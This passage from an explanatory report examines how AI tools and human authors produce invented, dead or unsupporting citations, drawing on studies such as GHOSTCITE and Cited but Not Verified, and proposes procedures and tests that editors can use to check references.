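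| Does it fairly represent what is known? | It correctly reports the one-day reduction but leaves out a larger trial that found none | A separate search of the literature |

An editor can use a live link to answer only the first question, and only if it opens the cited work. The editor has to read the page to answer the second question, and can't answer the third by reading that page.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, describe a real source that many writers have misused, a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other works have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that it covered only hospital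 patients. Even an author who correctly reported that "addiction was rare among hospital patients" would mislead her readers if her article were about pills taken at home and cited nothing else on addiction.

If the tool misses a relevant paper that the author would have found by searching herself, that is an omission error. The editor could confirm that all 60 references are real and accurate without learning that the larger trial exists.

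A test of a search tool has to measure what the tool leaves out. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calculates the share of cited claims that their sources support and weights it by how much of the key evidence the tool cites. If the weighting is a simple product, a tool whose sources support 90% of its cited claims, but which cites only four of the ten key papers, scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

### References to works that don't exist

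The largest count of invalid references comes from Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*. They examined 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security:

1. Their software extracted about 2.2 million citations and searched for each title in academic databases, then on the web.
2. It flagged 2,530 citations because even the closest title it found was less than 90% similar.
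3. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for the flagged works by hand, checking each at least twice.

Of the flagged citations, 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The invalid ones were 603 "ghost citations", the researchers' term for citations nobody could trace, and 136 that got the details of a real work wrong. In all, 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid citation.

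The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%, 81% above that average. That is about 235 of 14,607 papers, roughly 105 more than the earlier rate would have produced. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI agents writing whole sections with little supervision caused the rise, but they acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't establish this.

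The true numbers may be much higher. The software compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The researchers checked 400 citations that the software had accepted and found no invalid ones, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, the software would have missed more than 16,000 invalid citations out of 2.2 million.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) found a sharper change in a smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, which compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They looked for citations whose titles did not exist at the place cited, ignoring small slips such as misspellings. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of that year's 353 papers (3.7%), though some were reworded titles of real works. In one paper, more than half of the citations had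 such problems. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it for citations. Bienz and colleagues couldn't prove that AI had produced the false references, although the increase makes it likely.

Fang and colleagues cite an analysis by Sakai and colleagues, who found invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. In *sciwrite-lint*, Samsonau (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found 100 invented citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had missed each one.

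Lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York attorney submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned him. Any count of such filings is a minimum because it includes only those that somebody noticed. But courts probably catch a larger share of invented citations than peer review does, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases in a brief, while peer reviewers gain little by looking up references.

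How often a model invents references depends heavily on how people use it. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across the models and was 51% for GPT-5. Bienz and colleagues could not get the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT to invent a whole reference, but it still added words to titles and gave wrong authors and identifiers. One likely reason for the difference is that the ChatGPT website can search the web better than the models in Xu's test, which ran through an outside service whose search settings may not have worked fully. Xu's test also counted a reference as invalid if its title differed too much from the real one.

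### Live links and unsupported claims

Tools that search the web can also cite pages that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Some of these had once been real pages, but 3% to 13% of all the addresses had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and so had probably never existed.

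Dead links in AI answers are fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed as dead fell below 1%, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment.

However, a model can also replace a dead link with a link to some other page that opens. The experiment didn't test whether the new pages supported the claims. If they didn't, the correction would have removed the most visible sign that something was wrong.

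Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured support directly. They drew on a set of 130 research questions to test 14 models, each of which searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then opened every cited page, and another LLM judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

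| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and almost all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the claims passed. An editor who clicked each link and glanced at the headline would find almost nothing wrong. A newer model isn't always safer, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors in the table.

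The method may overstate the failures. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to support. To calibrate the judge, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, a small number for 14 models.

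People make this kind of mistake too. Samsonau cites a 2017 review by Mogull, who combined 15 studies of medical articles and estimated that 14.5% of citations misreported their source. An editor therefore can't assume that a human-written reference list is accurate. The two figures come from different fields and methods, so they don't show how much worse the models are than human authors.

Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less reliable as the models searched more. When the number of times the models could search or open a page rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links stayed live and relevant. The researchers think that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* suggests that seeing too little of each source may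 also contribute, since a small model's claims matched their sources better when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. A report with 100 citations may therefore look more thorough than one with ten even though a smaller share of its claims is accurate.

### Whether readers open the sources

Readers could catch many of these failures by opening the sources, but few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. When Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary of the search results, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites the same figure from a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center. Both figures probably come from the same data, so they should count as one finding.

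The figure doesn't prove that people neglect sources when it matters, because many searches are for trivial facts, such as a shop's opening hours, that aren't worth checking. In a user study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found more interest in checking sources, though still not much. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over a reference to preview it about 22% of the time and clicking one about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

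Most participants in Warren's experiment opened every document, but those documents were short and in the same window. A typical reference list gives an editor only the title of a long article on another website.

### How authors and reviewers check references

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits and analysed 94 valid responses:

| Group | Habit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Had at some time copied a formatted reference from the internet without checking it | 39 of 94 (41.5%) |
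| Users of AI tools | Had cited a paper that AI suggested without reading its full text | 13 of 75 (17.3%) |
| Peer reviewers | Did not check references carefully | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

The details are less alarming than the totals. Of the 39 people who had copied a reference unchecked, 26 said they did so rarely. Of the 23 reviewers who didn't check references carefully, 18 skimmed the list and five ignored it. With only 30 reviewers in the sample, the true share who don't check carefully could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The answers were also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

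Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often than those who didn't. But their survey was a questionnaire about habits, which can't measure how often people inserted invalid citations, and it doesn't show that AI made anyone more careless.

Careless citing is much older than LLMs. Samsonau reports that in 2003 Simkin and Roychowdhury traced how misprints spread between reference lists and estimated that authors copy 70 to 90% of citations without reading the original. In a recent example, Xu and colleagues found that sixteen papers in their collection cite a real article, on a method called AugMix, under the wrong title. The error may have come from the button that generates references on OpenReview, a website for peer review. An author who trusts such a button relies on automation in much the same way as one who trusts a chatbot.

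Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers to learn why reviewers miss these errors. The interviewees mostly saw checking citations as a low priority and the author's responsibility. They looked up the works that a paper's main argument depended on and skipped the background references. One said that perhaps three to five references in a list of a hundred were truly important.

The researchers then surveyed 203 people with reviewing experience. When asked what made it hard to check whether a source supported a claim, 88% chose lack of time, 63% chose difficulty finding the exact statement in the source, and 40% chose lack of access to it. Fewer than 5% of invited authors completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most.

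Reviewers also get little guidance on checking citations. Fang and colleagues read six major conferences' 2026 instructions and found that only one encouraged reviewers to look up cited works. Many reviewers wanted a tool that would find the supporting passage, and Vasconcelos's maze experiments suggest such a tool would help.

### Sampling a list of 60 references

An editor with limited time might check a random sample of the 60 references. Suppose that three of them are invented and she checks 15. That leaves 45 unchecked, so the chance that all three invented references are among them is

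(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.41

She will find nothing wrong about 41% of the time, and on average she will find fewer than one of the three. She would have to check 38 references to bring the chance of missing all three below 5%. A sample of 15 is better at exposing a very careless author. If ten references were invented, she would miss all of them only 4% of the time.

Checking only a quarter of a list is legitimate in some cases. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, recommends it for tools that extract information from papers they have already stored, where the papers certainly exist and errors are less common. Gogovi tells students to check every reference that a general chatbot generates.

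Software can make it practical to check that every reference exists. Bienz and colleagues' program searches several databases for each reference in a paper and typically leaves five to ten for a person to look up. Suppose it flags ten of the 60, including the three invented ones, and the editor needs three minutes to look up each. If she needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant passage in a source, she could look up all ten and read the sources for the 12 claims the argument depends on in the time she would have spent on the random sample.

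To compare the two methods, suppose also that eight of the 57 real sources don't support the claim, which is close to Mogull's rate, and that these eight are spread evenly through the list:

| | Read a random 15 | Check all 60 automatically, then read the 12 that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's time | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Invented references found, out of 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Misreported sources found, out of 8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
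| Misreported sources found among the 12 key claims, out of 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

With the random sample, the editor reads 15 sources instead of 12, so she finds slightly more misreported ones, but most of those support minor points. Using the second method, she finds four times as many of the errors that could change the article's conclusion.

These figures assume she notices every error in the sources she reads. If she caught 80%, as in the earlier examples, both methods would find fewer misreported sources, but the comparison between them would stay the same. The advantage in finding invented references depends on the software flagging all three and on the editor taking the flags seriously. Neither method would find the larger trial that the author's search tool missed.

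### A review procedure

The publisher could combine these steps in the following order. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a failure that the studies describe.

1. **List the expected evidence.** Before opening the reference list, someone who knows the field writes down the main studies she would expect to see and the strongest evidence against the article's conclusion. If she read the list first, it could shape her idea of what a complete list looks like.
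2. **Check that every work exists.** Software looks up all 60 references and compares the authors, year and identifier as well as the title. It also checks whether a journal has retracted any of them.
3. **Look up every flagged or undecided entry by hand.** The editor searches for the title and then checks the contents page of the journal or proceedings. If a work is hard to find, she asks the author for a copy. If even one turns out to be invented, she asks the author for a copy of every source.
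4. **Mark the references that carry the argument.** She asks of each one whether the conclusion would change if the source turned out to say something else.
5. **Read those sources.** For each, she finds the passage, reads the text around it and copies the supporting sentence into her notes. Having to copy a sentence makes it harder to look at a page without taking it in.
6. **Read a random few of the others.** This gives a rough idea of how careful the author was. If two out of ten are wrong, the rest need reading too.
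7. **Search for what is missing.** She compares the references with the list from the first step and searches a different database for later studies and contrary results.

If there isn't time for everything, she can drop the sixth step first. The first and last steps are the easiest to forget, because nothing in an author's finished list suggests that they are necessary.

The author can make the fifth step much faster by giving the supporting passage and its page number with each important reference, though the editor should still read the text around the passage.

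### What automatic checkers miss

Automatic checkers are good at finding dead links, retracted papers, titles that appear in no database, and identifiers that belong to a different work. They are less reliable for books, old articles and other works that databases cover poorly. Of the 2,530 citations that Xu's software flagged, 71% were valid or pointed to an ordinary website. That many false alarms could cause alert fatigue, leading an editor to dismiss the flag on an invented reference.

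Unlike most checkers, Samsonau's sciwrite-lint also downloads the cited papers where it can and uses an LLM to judge whether they support the claims. In a test on real papers, another LLM reviewed 379 of its warnings and classed 60% as false alarms, 14% as correct and 26% as uncertain. Samsonau has since changed how the program matches references, which should reduce the false alarms.

In its best result, the program detected 98.5% of the errors that Samsonau planted, all of which were either citation markers with no matching entry in the reference list or broken cross-references within the paper. This figure doesn't show how many invented references or misreported sources the program would catch, though a buyer could easily read it that way.

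The same paper shows that a reference to a real work can still contain errors. Its reference list gives the first names of Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo as Timothy, Arianna and Sylvie instead of Amanda, Carl and Simon. Checking only the title would miss this. The paper also says that *GHOSTCITE* had documented the same fabricated citation in 16 papers, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a real article cited under the wrong title. An editor would have to read *GHOSTCITE* to notice this mistake.

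False references can also get into the records that checkers use. Xu and colleagues found a citation that appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited it, with no sign of the work itself. Bienz and colleagues traced an otherwise untraceable conference reference to an unfinished paper on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a document. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A checker that accepted either record would mark the reference as real. If the author's search tool and the editor's checker draw on the same database, their agreement adds no evidence that the reference is real.

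Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, at 56%, recognised all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. Newer models with better search may do well, but a publisher should test them on references it already knows to be valid or invalid before relying on them.

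The most likely form of over-reliance is to read a green tick as approval of the whole citation, when it means only that the software found a matching record. An editor who thinks it means the source supports the claim may stop reading sources she would otherwise have opened, and the checker will then cause omission errors. Unmarked figures in Spatharioti's colour-coded search tool could pose the same danger.

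A publisher can test for this by planting three kinds of error in practice manuscripts: invented references, claims altered so that their real sources no longer support them, and the omission of an important study that contradicts the conclusion. Half of the editors would use the checker and half would not, and the publisher would count how many errors of each kind each group found. If the editors with the checker found more of the invented references but fewer of the altered claims than the other group, the ticks would be discouraging them from reading the sources. The publisher could then change the label from "verified" to "record found" and repeat the test.
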